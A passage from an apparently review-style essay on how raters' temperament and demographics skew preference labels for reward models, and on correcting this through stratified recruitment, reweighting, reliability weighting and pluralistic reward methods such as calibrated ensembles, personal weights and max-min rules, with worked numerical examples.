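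Raters' severity also persisted during the study. When Raj fitted the method to each person's earlier ratings and tested it on their later ones, the error still fell by 7.55%. But people spent too little time in the study for this to establish a disposition. Of six demographic characteristics, only gender was reliably linked to the offsets, and it explained just 1.8% of their variance. Either temperament or scoring habits could explain some of the rest.

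PEBS cannot correct the effect of temperament on choices, because neither the offset nor a positive slope changes which response scores higher. The reward model therefore picked the preferred response in 68.3% of pairs with and without the correction. On MultiPref, a data set of ordered preferences instead of numerical ratings, PEBS reduced the error by only 0.47%.

### How many raters a response needs

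One person's rating is a weak predictor of how other people would rate the same response. Broukhim and colleagues took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two responses, and had 94 people either read or listen to the responses. They then estimated reliability, defined here as the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between responses rather than from differences between raters or random error.

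| Raters per response | Reliability, text | Reliability, audio | Usual description |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.24 | 0.31 | Poor |
| Three or four | About 0.5 to 0.6 | About 0.6 | Moderate for most |
| About nine | 0.74 | 0.81 | Nearly good for text, good for audio |

The usual minimum for good reliability is 0.75. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings made by language models, calculates the number of raters needed to reach it as 3 × (1 − ρ) / ρ, rounded up, where ρ is the reliability of one rater. For Broukhim and colleagues' data, the formula gives ten raters for text and seven for audio. Differences in raters' severity count as error in this calculation, so correcting for them could reduce the number of raters needed.

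Highly reliable ratings can still come from unrepresentative raters, since nine unusually cautious people could agree closely. A study of temperament also needs many judgments from each rater to estimate that person's leanings, whereas a study of response quality needs many raters for each response.

### A design that separates the explanations

Researchers could separate these explanations by measuring traits in advance, repeating some comparisons and spreading the work over several sessions. As in the studies proposed earlier, raters would answer the trait questionnaires at least a week before labelling, then compare pairs that differed in one feature. They would be new to labelling, so months of earlier work could not have affected their answers. They would complete four sessions at least a week apart, each with 40 new pairs. Before each session, they would report how tired and stressed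 they were and how much distressing material they had recently read.

Raters would see some pairs again later in the same session and others in a later session. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with at least 20 other items in between. The repeats should reverse the order of the responses, because Broukhim and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to whichever response came second. Raters would also score some responses one at a time, which would show whether a difference in scores also appeared in choices.

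Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results:

| Source of the difference | Same pair, same session | Same pair, weeks later | Scores and choices | Trait measured in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition | Mostly the same choice | Mostly the same choice | Both differ | Predicts choices |
| Passing state | Mostly the same choice | Choice changes with the state | Both differ | Predicts little |
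| Scale use | Mostly the same choice | Mostly the same choice | Only scores differ | Predicts no choices |
| Unstable answers | Choice often changes | Choice often changes | No consistent difference | Predicts little |

Real data would contain a mixture of these patterns, and some of the causes may be linked. An anxious person may be cautious by temperament and also feel stressed more often, so controlling for stress could remove part of the trait's effect. Random assignment would help. For example, researchers could randomly choose which raters see distressing prompts before they label. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that such experiments need ethical review because they could harm people with past trauma.

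Several sessions would also make a trait easier to detect. Suppose raters' lasting tendencies to choose hedged answers have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and each rater's results also vary between sessions, with a standard deviation of 6 points from passing states and 8 from chance. One session would then measure the lasting tendency with a reliability of 0.5, and the average of four sessions would have a reliability of 0.8. If risk tolerance had a correlation of 0.2 with the lasting tendency, researchers would need about 390 raters to have an 80% chance of detecting it with one session each, or about 240 raters with four sessions each.

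## Choosing and reweighting raters

If raters are more cautious or more trusting than the people a model serves, a developer can recruit different raters or give some labels more weight than others. Either way, the developer first has to choose whose judgment the labels should represent. Liu and colleagues argue that when raters disagree, the main challenge is deciding what to estimate, and that a richer statistical model cannot settle this.

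### Whose judgment counts

Coyne's three roles for raters lead to different corrections. For example, a developer might find that trusting raters miss more false statements and cautious raters choose more hedged answers.

If raters are only meant to apply the designers' judgment, both findings matter only where the labels differ from what the designers would have chosen. In that case, the designers can overrule any label they disagree with, and the public's mix of temperaments is irrelevant.

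When raters judge a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, a trait that leads them to miss errors makes their ratings worse evidence. The developer would do better to hire pharmacists, or to give more weight to raters who do well on questions with known answers, than to match the pool to the public. A representative pool from a trusting public would miss the errors too.

Raters can also provide evidence about what the public thinks, for example whether people find an expression offensive. In that case, the raters' mix of temperaments needs to match the public's. Coyne adds that the developer should record what share of raters said yes, not just the majority's answer, because the division of opinion is part of what the developer wants to know.

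If raters have authority to decide a question, a cautious rater's preference is closer to a vote than to a measurement. Coyne's example of such a question is whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy. According to Coyne, raters can have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to accept their decisions.

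One label can mix these roles. A rater who prefers the hedged answer about ibuprofen may be overestimating the danger, which is a factual mistake, or giving the true risk more weight, which is a difference in values. Coyne recommends splitting the work into separate questions, each with its own raters and rules. Pharmacists could judge whether the answer is accurate, and a representative panel could judge how much caution it should show. Coyne accepts that the proposal leaves open how much each judgment should count.

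Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, make a similar distinction between tasks. Disagreement over how many words a document contains means that someone made a mistake, but identifying sexist language requires people to rely on their own beliefs, so their disagreement is worth keeping. Kraus and Kroll warn against using detailed rules to force agreement on such tasks. They give the example of researchers whose rules for classifying television violence put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. But they also argue against keeping every label, since people make careless mistakes on subjective tasks too.

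### Recruiting set shares of each group

In stratified sampling, a developer divides the target population into groups, called strata, and recruits a set number of people from each. If half the public is cautious, a developer who needs 40 raters hires 20 cautious and 20 risk-tolerant people. A random draw of 40 would contain the right mix on average, but the share of cautious people in any one draw would typically be off by about 8 percentage points. With 1,000 raters the typical error is 1.6 points, so stratification helps small pools most.

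In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States, using 22 strata defined by age, ethnicity and politics within each country. They collected between 1,848 and 2,636 chatbot comparisons from each stratum. Prolific, where all three work, already holds these details about its members. To stratify by risk tolerance, a developer would have to question applicants first and turn some away. If 30% of applicants were risk-tolerant, the developer would need to question about 67 to find 20 who were.

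### Counting labels differently

Reweighting corrects the mix after the raters have finished. Each label receives a weight:

weight = stratum's share of the target population / stratum's share of the labels

In a variant of the earlier invented example, 70% of the raters are cautious, compared with 50% of the public. Each rater contributes the same number of labels.

| Group | Share of public | Share of pool | Weight | Chooses the hedged answer |
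|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 70% | 0.71 | 70% |
| Risk-tolerant | 50% | 30% | 1.67 | 50% |

To apply the weights, the developer multiplies each label's contribution to the training objective by its weight. Weighting lowers the hedged answer's win rate from 64% to 60%, the rate it would have among the public, and its score advantage from 0.58 to 0.41. With a penalty strength of 0.1, optimal fine-tuning would multiply the hedged answer's odds by about 58 instead of 315.

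Weighting makes the estimate noisier, because it relies more heavily on fewer people. A standard approximation for the number of equally weighted labels that would be as informative is

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

For 1,000 labels in the example, this gives 840, a loss of 16%. The standard error of the hedged answer's share rises from 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points, which is small compared with the 4-point bias that reweighting removes. With only 40 labels, the standard error would rise from 7.6 to 8.4 points, and the total error from bias and chance would hardly change.

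The loss grows quickly as the pool becomes more lopsided. If only 5% of the raters were risk-tolerant, their labels would need a weight of 10, and 1,000 labels would give only as much precision as about 190 equally weighted ones. In a pool of 100 people, five would supply half the total weight, so the result would depend heavily on who those five were.

These figures treat labels as independent, but labels from one person tend to resemble each other, so collecting more of them from the same five people would not solve the problem. The weights must also use shares of labels rather than shares of people when some raters label far more than others, as in Anthropic's early preference data.

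### What the weights require

To calculate these weights, a developer needs to measure the trait in every rater and have survey data on the same question from the target population. Every stratum also needs some raters, because weighting can't make up for a group that gave no labels. Even then, weighting removes the bias only if the raters in each stratum label as the rest of the public in that stratum would. Risk-tolerant people who do online piecework, for example, may label differently from other risk-tolerant people.

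Preference labels alone cannot show whether the average rater favours a feature of a response, such as hedging, more than the public does. *BA-DPO* (2026) proves this for a model in which each rater has a personal leaning towards such a feature. Raising every rater's leaning towards hedging by the same amount, and lowering the value of hedging in the reward model to match, leaves the probability of every label unchanged. The labels can still show how much more one rater favours hedging than another, if the raters are linked through enough shared comparisons.

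Errors in measuring the trait weaken the correction. Bagaïni and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.61 for self-reported risk tolerance. If scores follow a normal distribution, a question with that reliability would put about one person in five on the wrong side of the midpoint. If this happens equally often to cautious and risk-tolerant people, the question would classify 62% of the pool as cautious when the true share is 70%. Weights based on that figure would reduce the true cautious share only to about 64%. The hedged answer would still win nearly 63% of comparisons, so the correction would remove only about a third of the bias.

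Weighting by a trait that doesn't affect the labels adds noise without correcting anything. Demographic weights may often do this when the concern is raters' temperament. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), raters made about 23,000 judgments about which of two actions was preferable. They chose the action that expressed a given psychological trait about equally often regardless of their nationality, age or gender, so weighting by those categories would have changed little. However, the study did not record the raters' own traits.

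### A test with simulated raters

Copying labels is a simple way to apply weights. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested population-aligned instance replication, which duplicates labels from groups with too few raters. They started with 3,000 tweets, each labelled as offensive or not by 15 people. They imagined a population in which half the people were 5 to 30 percentage points more likely than average to see a tweet as offensive, and half were 5 to 30 points less likely.

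A representative training set contained six simulated labels from each type of rater per tweet. A skewed set had six from the less sensitive type and three from the more sensitive type, which gives weights of 0.75 and 1.5 respectively. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so the researchers included each label from the more sensitive type twice.

They trained a text classifier on each set and compared its predicted probability that a tweet was offensive with the share of people who had called it offensive. For the skewed set, the gap between the two grew as the types differed more. For the repaired set, the gap stayed close to that of the representative set. F1, a common measure of accuracy on yes-or-no questions, barely differed between the sets. A developer who checked only F1 would have missed the problem, and the same could happen with a reward model.

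Copying did not clearly help with hate speech, which was much rarer in the data. It looked more promising on just the tweets that had split the original raters almost evenly, where temperament is also most likely to matter.

The test favoured the method because the researchers knew every simulated rater's type without error, and only type made raters differ systematically. They also studied labels on single tweets, not choices between responses. Copying labels can also be less exact than weighting them. In the example of cautious raters, the weights of 0.71 and 1.67 have a ratio of 3 to 7. Using each cautious label once and each risk-tolerant label twice would leave the cautious share at 54%. An exact match needs three copies of each cautious label and seven of each risk-tolerant label, which makes the data set more than four times as large without adding information.

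The labels used to test a model may need weights too. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026) found that, in health survey data, using weights in evaluation made a larger and more consistent difference than using them in training. Models trained with and without weights looked much alike until the researchers weighted the test. If the same holds for preference labels, a developer who tests a corrected reward model on labels from the old, overly cautious pool may see no improvement.

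### Borrowing strength between small groups

Strata with few raters give unreliable estimates. Multilevel regression with poststratification, a method from opinion polling, deals with this by first using a statistical model to estimate each stratum's preferences, pulling estimates for small strata towards what similar people chose. If a stratum contained four very cautious raters who all chose the hedged answer, the model's estimate of how often such people choose it would still be below 100%. The researcher then averages these estimates, weighting each stratum by its share of the population. *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2020) stresses that the variables defining the strata must predict the outcome, so this method also needs a measure of any trait that affects raters' choices.

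*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) applied the first step to 1,340 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by between 60 and 104 people. It found that ethnicity and gender together had effects that neither had alone. Petrova and colleagues applied both steps to pairwise choices. Their model gives each chatbot an overall score, with adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics, and uses census figures to weight each adjustment.

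Chatbot rankings varied most by age. A chatbot's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. One of Mistral's models came second among Britons aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those over 55. Ranks can exaggerate small differences, though, and many of the 28 chatbots were statistically indistinguishable.

The same model could estimate adjustments for levels of risk tolerance, and a developer could use the weighted scores to train a reward model. Petrova and colleagues used their weighted scores only to rank finished chatbots. They also found that people rated two chatbots equal on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, but called a tie only 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner. Ordinary conversations may seldom give a cautious person anything to object to, and weighting cannot recover differences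 between raters that the comparisons did not reveal.

### Weighting by reliability

Some methods estimate how reliable each rater is and give unreliable raters less influence. This is suitable when raters are providing evidence about a fact. *RE-PO* (2025) applied this approach to 227 raters in the MultiPref data set. On an automated test that adjusts for the length of answers, it raised one Llama model's win rate to 41.1%, from 36.7% with ordinary direct preference optimisation. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) also weights each comparison by how strongly reliable raters agree about it.

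Such methods could make an unrepresentative pool even less representative. In a pool that is 70% cautious, risk-tolerant raters will disagree with the majority more often. A method that infers reliability from agreement may reduce their weight as if they were careless, even though matching the public would require increasing it. Comparisons that divide the two groups would also count for less. The better score on the automated test would not reveal this, because the test does not measure whether the model represents the public.

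### Models trained on different groups' labels

The most direct evidence on how the choice of raters affects a trained model concerns demographic groups. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which produced 27,375 ratings.

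All the prompts were about gender, and many were hostile. The responses came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and they disagreed on 85% of them.

The researchers then fine-tuned seven open models separately on labels from different groups, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers.

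| Groups compared | Difference in ratings of the same material | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Men against women | 18% lower odds of a higher toxicity rating | 3.4 points more toxic |
| Conservatives against liberals | 27% higher odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness | 5.0 points less emotionally aware |
| Black against White participants | 44% higher odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness | 4.7 points less emotionally aware |

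When Ali and colleagues write that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, the 18% is a difference in odds, as the regression tables in the extended version of *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* show. If 50% of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45% of comparable men would. The tables report tests of 70 demographic differences across the five qualities. Seven were significant, compared with the three or four expected by chance, and most of the seven were too strong for chance to explain easily.

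The models differ as one would expect if some groups of raters were more lenient than others. A person who readily sees emotional awareness in an answer may approve of one that a stricter person would reject. This could reflect a difference in severity more than in preference. Each participant saw only five randomly drawn responses, so few would have rated two answers to the same prompt. Many of the training pairs therefore probably compared scores from different people, and differences in severity would not cancel out in those pairs.

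These effects are small, given that each comparison replaced one group entirely with another. If the effect is proportional to the mix, raising the share of men in a pool from 50% to 70% would make the model about 0.7 points more toxic. The effects appeared across seven models, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain them. But all seven were trained on labels from the same participants, only 138 of whom were Black. A different sample of Black participants might have produced a different result, and training more models on the same labels cannot rule this out.

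The automated scoring may also be unreliable. Two experts checked 50 of GPT-4o-mini's scores and agreed with it 85% of the time. Random errors would matter little over many answers, but GPT-4o-mini may score emotional awareness by standards similar to those of liberal or White participants. A model trained on those participants' labels would then score higher because of that similarity.

### Five ways of handling disagreement

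Ali and colleagues also trained models on everyone's toxicity ratings, combined in five ways. The table shows how much toxicity fell, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the models before fine-tuning.

| Treatment of the ratings | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average them | 0.229 |
| Use the most common rating | 0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only responses on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

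Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. The researchers conclude that disagreement between raters carries useful information and that including more perspectives makes models safer.

The results fit a simpler explanation at least as well, which is that the benefit came from using all the information about how toxic a response seemed, whether or not the training data showed that people disagreed. Averaging erases the disagreement, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting did hardly better than using one person's rating, perhaps because three people choosing among five options will often give three different answers, and the researchers broke ties at random. The amount of data also varied, since keeping every rating gave the most examples and requiring full agreement left few.

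Lower toxicity is also a strange measure of how well a model represents its raters. Using it assumes that there is a correct standard and that GPT-4o-mini applies it. If raters get to decide how blunt a model should be, they might not choose the least toxic one. To test representation, the researchers would have to ask a new sample of the public which trained model they preferred.

The study also used hostile questions about gender and a model with no safety training, so there was a lot of toxicity to remove. The choice of method might matter much less for questions about painkillers or travel plans. The study didn't measure any psychological traits, so it shows that the choice of raters can affect a model, but not that their temperament does.

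### The costs of measuring traits

Weighting by temperament creates a privacy problem. An audit of the pool needs only anonymous answers, but to weight labels a company has to link each person's answers to their work. Eckman and colleagues warn that publishing the weights may raise confidentiality concerns. In the example above, anyone whose labels have a weight of 1.67 must be risk-tolerant. A company could also use the linked answers to decide whom to hire or dismiss, so it would be safer for an outside body to keep the questionnaires and pass on only the weights.

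Raters may also misreport their traits if the answer affects their chances of work, and nobody can verify that a rater enjoys risk the way they could verify an age. When a stratum is rare, even a little dishonesty can distort its data. Suppose 2% of applicants belong to the stratum, and 5% of the rest falsely claim to because it pays better. About 71% of those claiming to belong would be impostors, and their labels would receive the large weight meant for the rare group.

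Some evidence on self-reports is more reassuring. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) recruited 104 people through Prolific according to whether they had personal experience of the subject they would label, such as immigration. Later self-reports matched the recruitment records for 97 of them. Most of the seven mismatches arose where the later question was broader than the one used for recruitment. But consistent answers may not be honest, since someone who lied to get the work could repeat the lie. It is therefore safer to ask about traits after hiring, as with an audit.

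The number of strata also grows quickly. Five levels of risk tolerance and five of interpersonal trust make 25 groups. Adding three age groups, two genders and five countries raises the number to 750. Even the 3,603 raters in Community Alignment would average fewer than five per group, and many groups would be empty. A multilevel model can help by assuming that groups resemble one another, but it cannot learn much about a combination of traits that hardly any rater has.

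Random selection from the public avoids much of this because it balances every trait, including those nobody has thought to measure. In 95% of random samples of 1,000 people, the share of cautious raters would be within about 3 percentage points of the public's. But many people decline to take part, and those who accept may differ in temperament from those who don't. A developer could therefore select people at random, measure one or two traits in a pilot, and weight raters only by the traits that predict their labels.

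## Keeping differences between raters in the reward model

Reweighting changes how much each rater counts, but the reward model still gives every response a single score. Even if the pool were perfectly representative, a 60 to 40 split would produce a model that mostly served the 60%. Pluralistic aggregation keeps the differences between raters instead of averaging them. Most of its methods need no questionnaire about temperament, because they work from the raters' choices.

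Suppose 60% of raters are cautious and always prefer a hedged answer about ibuprofen, while 40% are risk-tolerant and always prefer a direct one. Each rater gets a utility of 1 from the answer they prefer and 0 from the other. An ordinary reward model scores the hedged answer 0.41 higher, and a language model strongly optimised for that score almost always hedges.

### A range of scores for each response

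In distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose as a remedy for hidden variables, the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each response. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and calculates choices from

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((mean of a − mean of b) / √(variance of a + variance of b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second, categorical version predicts how likely a response is to have each of several fixed scores. Training adjusts the predictions until they make the observed choices as probable as possible.

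With two possible scores, 0 and 1, the categorical version could give the hedged answer a 60% chance of scoring 1 and the direct answer a 40% chance. If it draws the two scores independently, the hedged answer scores higher 36% of the time and they tie 48% of the time. Counting each tie as half a win, the hedged answer wins 60% of comparisons, as in the labels.

To detect a hidden variable, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from the responses themselves:

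r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within a response)

In the example, the mean scores are 0.6 and 0.4, so their variance is 0.01. The variance within each response is 0.24, and r² is 0.04. If every rater preferred the hedged answer, r² would be 1.

The researchers tested the measure on the data set that mixes helpfulness labels with harmlessness labels. The mean-and-variance version gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the labels lowered r² in both versions, but 0.53 was the result for the mixture in one version and for harmlessness alone in the other. A developer therefore can't tell from an r² value alone whether the labels mix standards, and needs a comparable data set to judge it against.

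A low r² also doesn't identify the hidden variable, because the labels would look the same if there were no camps and every rater chose the hedged answer at random 60% of the time. The method predicts each response's scores separately, so it doesn't capture that the people who like the hedged answer are the ones who dislike the direct answer.

A developer can still use the range to avoid responses that some raters strongly dislike. To do this, Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by the bottom 1% of their predicted scores. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, the categorical model then scored the harmful response higher in 13.4% of pairs, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same mixed labels. It was two percentage points less accurate than the ordinary model on helpfulness comparisons.

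In the ibuprofen case, the hedged and direct answers tie under this rule, since each has a good chance of scoring 0. A compromise that gives the dose and then the main warnings would beat both answers if each group valued it at 0.55. The rule is itself a form of risk aversion that the developer chooses, and it could make a model more cautious even if most raters were risk-tolerant.

### Several reward models that vote

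Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of reward models, called an ensemble, and give each a weight. The ensemble is calibrated if, for any two responses, the weighted share of models that score one higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. They measure the error as

error = average of (share of model votes − share of raters)²

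A single model that picks the hedged answer has an error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Combining two models, one that picks the hedged answer with a weight of 0.6 and one that picks the other answer with a weight of 0.4, gives an error of zero.

The ensemble can be much smaller than the pool of raters. If a developer could exactly copy the preferences of 25 randomly chosen raters, the expected error would be at most 0.25/25, or 0.01, regardless of the pool's size. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed grows only in proportion to 1/error. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient procedure can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble.

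They therefore add one model at a time. The first trains on the share of raters who preferred each response. If it picks the hedged answer, the ensemble's share for that answer is 100% and the raters' share is 60%, an error of −40 points. The second model trains on these errors, so it learns most from the pairs where the first model's error is largest. The developer then adjusts the weights and repeats the process.

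On four public data sets, ensembles of two to four models often matched the raters' shares better than any single model that gives its whole vote to one response. Improvement tapered off at about six models. In one of the data sets, the "raters" were ten reward models. The comparison also favours the ensemble, because an ordinary reward model's scores can be read as probabilities instead of all-or-nothing votes. The score difference of 0.41 corresponds to a 60% chance of preferring the hedged answer, which matches the raters perfectly.

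The ensemble helps in the next step, when the developer can fine-tune a separate language model for each reward model. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users several answers or merging them into one, letting users pick the model that suits them, or choosing a model at random according to the weights. Random choice keeps the variety but pleases fewer people in this example. If users have the same mix of preferences as the raters, 52% get the answer they prefer (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60% if everyone gets the hedged answer.

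Calibration also requires several labels for every pair. If the population splits 60 to 40 on a pair, four raters will all agree about 16% of the time, which makes the pair look uncontroversial. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to learn the share of raters who prefer each response from single labels. A language model outputs the probability p that a rater would prefer the second response and receives a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the rater preferred it and 0 otherwise. The average reward is highest when p equals the true share. If that share is 60%, the average reward is 0.76 when p is 0.6, 0.75 when p is 0.5 and 0.60 when p is 1.

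With a budget of 50,000 labels, collecting one label on each of 50,000 pairs worked better than collecting ten on each of 5,000. For one model, the mean squared error was 0.076 with single labels and 0.097 with ten per pair, although simply rescaling the untrained model's probabilities gave 0.084. Gemini produced all the labels while playing randomly chosen characters, so the result still needs testing with people. The method also predicts only the share of raters who prefer each option, not the separate points of view that an ensemble offers.

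Neither approach can show whether a stable trait lies behind the split. Suppose 60% of raters choose the hedged answer about ibuprofen and 60% choose the hedged answer about a tenancy dispute. The same people might have chosen the hedged answer both times, as we would expect from a general disposition. But the overlap could be as small as 20% of raters, which would suggest that views on medicine and law are separate. Halpern and colleagues discard the raters' identities, so many different populations could have produced the same shares.

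### Personal weights on shared features

If the data record which rater made each choice, a reward model can learn what each person values. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) use the formula

score for a rater = weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + …

The features describe the response and are the same for everyone, while each rater has their own weights. The model learns both the features and the weights from all the raters' choices, without anyone naming the features in advance.

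In the ibuprofen case, if one feature captured hedging, cautious raters would get a positive weight on it and risk-tolerant raters a negative one. The extra value a rater places on hedging was defined earlier as β × z, the effect of the trait multiplied by the rater's level of it. The rater's personal weight estimates that product directly, so the developer doesn't need to know β or z.

For a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights. If the user picks the hedged answer in eight of ten pairs that differ by one unit of hedging, the best-fitting weight on hedging is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The standard error with so few choices is 0.79, so the user might have no real preference for hedging. With 30 choices in the same proportion, the standard error falls to 0.46.

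Barreto and colleagues also show why more labels from each rater cannot replace more raters. The variance in their error bound has the form

(variation within raters / labels per rater + variation between raters) / number of raters

Suppose the variance is 0.2 within raters and 0.05 between them. With 40 raters who give 25 labels each, the standard error of the mean is 0.038. Unlimited labels from the same 40 people would reduce it only to 0.035, while one label each from 1,000 people would reduce it to 0.016. In practice each rater has to give more than one label, because a single choice reveals very little about a person's weights.

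The researchers tested the method on simulated raters who each liked or disliked 13 features of a text, such as its length or the number of adverbs. After ten choices from a new rater, the method predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices. Adjusting only the last layer of an ordinary reward model did no better than leaving the model unchanged. This would be expected if half the raters like a feature and half dislike it, because their labels cancel out and an ordinary model is unlikely to learn to represent the feature.

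Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when given the same ten choices in a prompt. But those choices reflected 13 random tastes, including one for adverbs, a combination unlike anything people normally express, so the result may be weak evidence of how well language models can guess real preferences. A second test used existing reward models in place of people, and the method matched or beat an ordinary reward model in most cases. The models used in place of people reflect averages over many people, and Barreto and colleagues expect a larger benefit with individuals.

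*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats each rater as a mixture of a few typical raters, or prototypes. For example, someone who usually prefers hedging might be 90% a cautious prototype and 10% a risk-tolerant one. For a new rater, the method has to estimate only one weight per prototype. After ten choices from each new rater, it predicted 91.6% of their choices correctly, compared with about 55% for the best earlier method.

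The task was easy because the researchers used a version of the data in which one group always preferred longer summaries and the other always preferred shorter ones. The model only had to classify each rater into one of two groups. Real raters vary in how cautious they are, and the same person's caution may differ between medicine and money. Because a mixture cannot go beyond its prototypes, the method would also treat someone more cautious than the most cautious prototype as identical to it.

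### Learning from choices and response times

A language model can also adapt to a person without any change to its parameters if its prompt contains some of that person's earlier choices. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove that this can fail for people unlike those in the training data, even with unlimited examples. It fails because the relation between a person's preference weights and their choices is curved, and the model they analyse can only undo a straight-line relation. Their proof covers a simplified model with one layer, although they describe adaptation from choices alone as fundamentally impossible. A method that fits the curve directly, as Barreto and colleagues' does, does not have this limit.

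Their solution is to record how long people take. In the psychological model they use, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one option, and this happens faster when the preference is stronger. If choices count as +1 or −1, then

utility gap = average choice / (2 × average response time)

When the gap grows from 4 to 40, a person's choices barely change, but their average response time falls from 0.12 units to about 0.01. Response times can therefore show differences between strong preferences that choices alone cannot.

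Sun and colleagues tested this on 42 people who chose between pairs of gambles, each with an even chance of one of two foods. Given 16 earlier choices from people outside the training data, GPT-2 correctly predicted 63.1% of their new choices, and adding response times raised this to 70.5%. The data are unusually relevant to risk tolerance, because a person who dislikes uncertainty would avoid a gamble between a favourite food and a hated one. But the researchers did not measure risk tolerance separately.

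Response times would be harder to interpret for chatbot answers. A long response takes longer to read whatever the rater thinks of it, and a rater who clicks quickly without reading looks like one with a strong preference. Sun and colleagues accept that reliable times may be difficult to collect.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Under a max-min rule, the developer tries to get the best possible outcome for whichever group does worst. Sun and colleagues trace the rule's use with human feedback to a 2024 paper by Chakraborty and co-authors, who showed that a single reward model cannot represent sufficiently diverse preferences. The developer sorts raters into groups, for example by how similar their choices are, and trains a reward model for each group. Fine-tuning then raises the lowest average score among the groups.

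If the model gives the hedged answer with probability q, cautious users get an average utility of q and risk-tolerant users get 1 − q. The lower of the two is highest when q is 0.5. This result doesn't depend on group size, so it would be the same if only 1% of raters were risk-tolerant. If the compromise worth 0.55 to both groups were available, the model would always give that instead.

The rule's result depends heavily on how the developer compares utilities between groups. If risk-tolerant people valued the direct answer at 4 instead of 1, their average would be 4 × (1 − q), and the two averages would be equal at q = 0.8. The model would then give the direct answer only 20% of the time, because the people who value it more need it less often to reach the same average. The developer can't estimate these values from the choices of raters who always choose the same way. A small group of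 careless or malicious raters could also gain as much influence as everyone else if the developer treated them as a group.

In jury methods, a rater-specific model predicts how each person in the pool would vote, and the developer sets the balance by deciding who sits on the jury. If 11 jurors were drawn at random from the ibuprofen pool, the hedged answer would win about 75% of the time, so a developer would draw many juries and use the typical result. With equal numbers of cautious and risk-tolerant jurors, the vote would be tied. The developer can change the jury from one subject to another without retraining, unlike the weights in a training set. This would suit Coyne's proposal to put different questions to different raters.

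The developer still needs a reason for choosing particular jurors. Choosing them by how much they are predicted to like hedged answers would determine the result in advance. Balancing the jury on measured risk tolerance would be easier to defend, but it would require the questionnaire that these methods otherwise avoid.

The table shows how many users get the answer they prefer under each rule, if 60% of users are cautious and only the two original answers are available.

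| Method | Answer given | Cautious users | Risk-tolerant users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | Hedged | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Range of scores, highest mean | Hedged | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Calibrated ensemble, chosen at random | Hedged 60%, direct 40% | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Personal weights, perfect predictions | Whichever the user prefers | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Max-min | Hedged 50%, direct 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

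Personal weights far outperform the alternatives in the table only because its figures assume perfect predictions. If the model predicted 70% of users' preferences correctly, 70% of users would be satisfied. If its accuracy were below 60%, giving everyone the hedged answer would satisfy more people.

### A test with real harm ratings

The PluriHarms data give some evidence on how well models can predict individual raters' harm scores. Li and colleagues split their 150 prompts into 100 examples and 50 test prompts, and asked language models to predict each rater's scores. With no examples, GPT-4.1 was off by 26.3 points out of 100 on average. Showing it everyone's average ratings of the 100 prompts reduced the error only to 25.4 points, but showing it the rater's own ratings reduced it to 19.6. GPT-5's errors were nearly the same.

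This is a real improvement, but much of it may come from severity, a rater's habit of scoring high or low. A hundred examples make this habit obvious, and Li and colleagues did not test a prediction that corrected the average ratings for it alone. As with Raj's correction of the PRISM ratings, the error could fall a lot without the model learning which of two responses a person would choose. Also, few users would rate 100 prompts to set up a chatbot.

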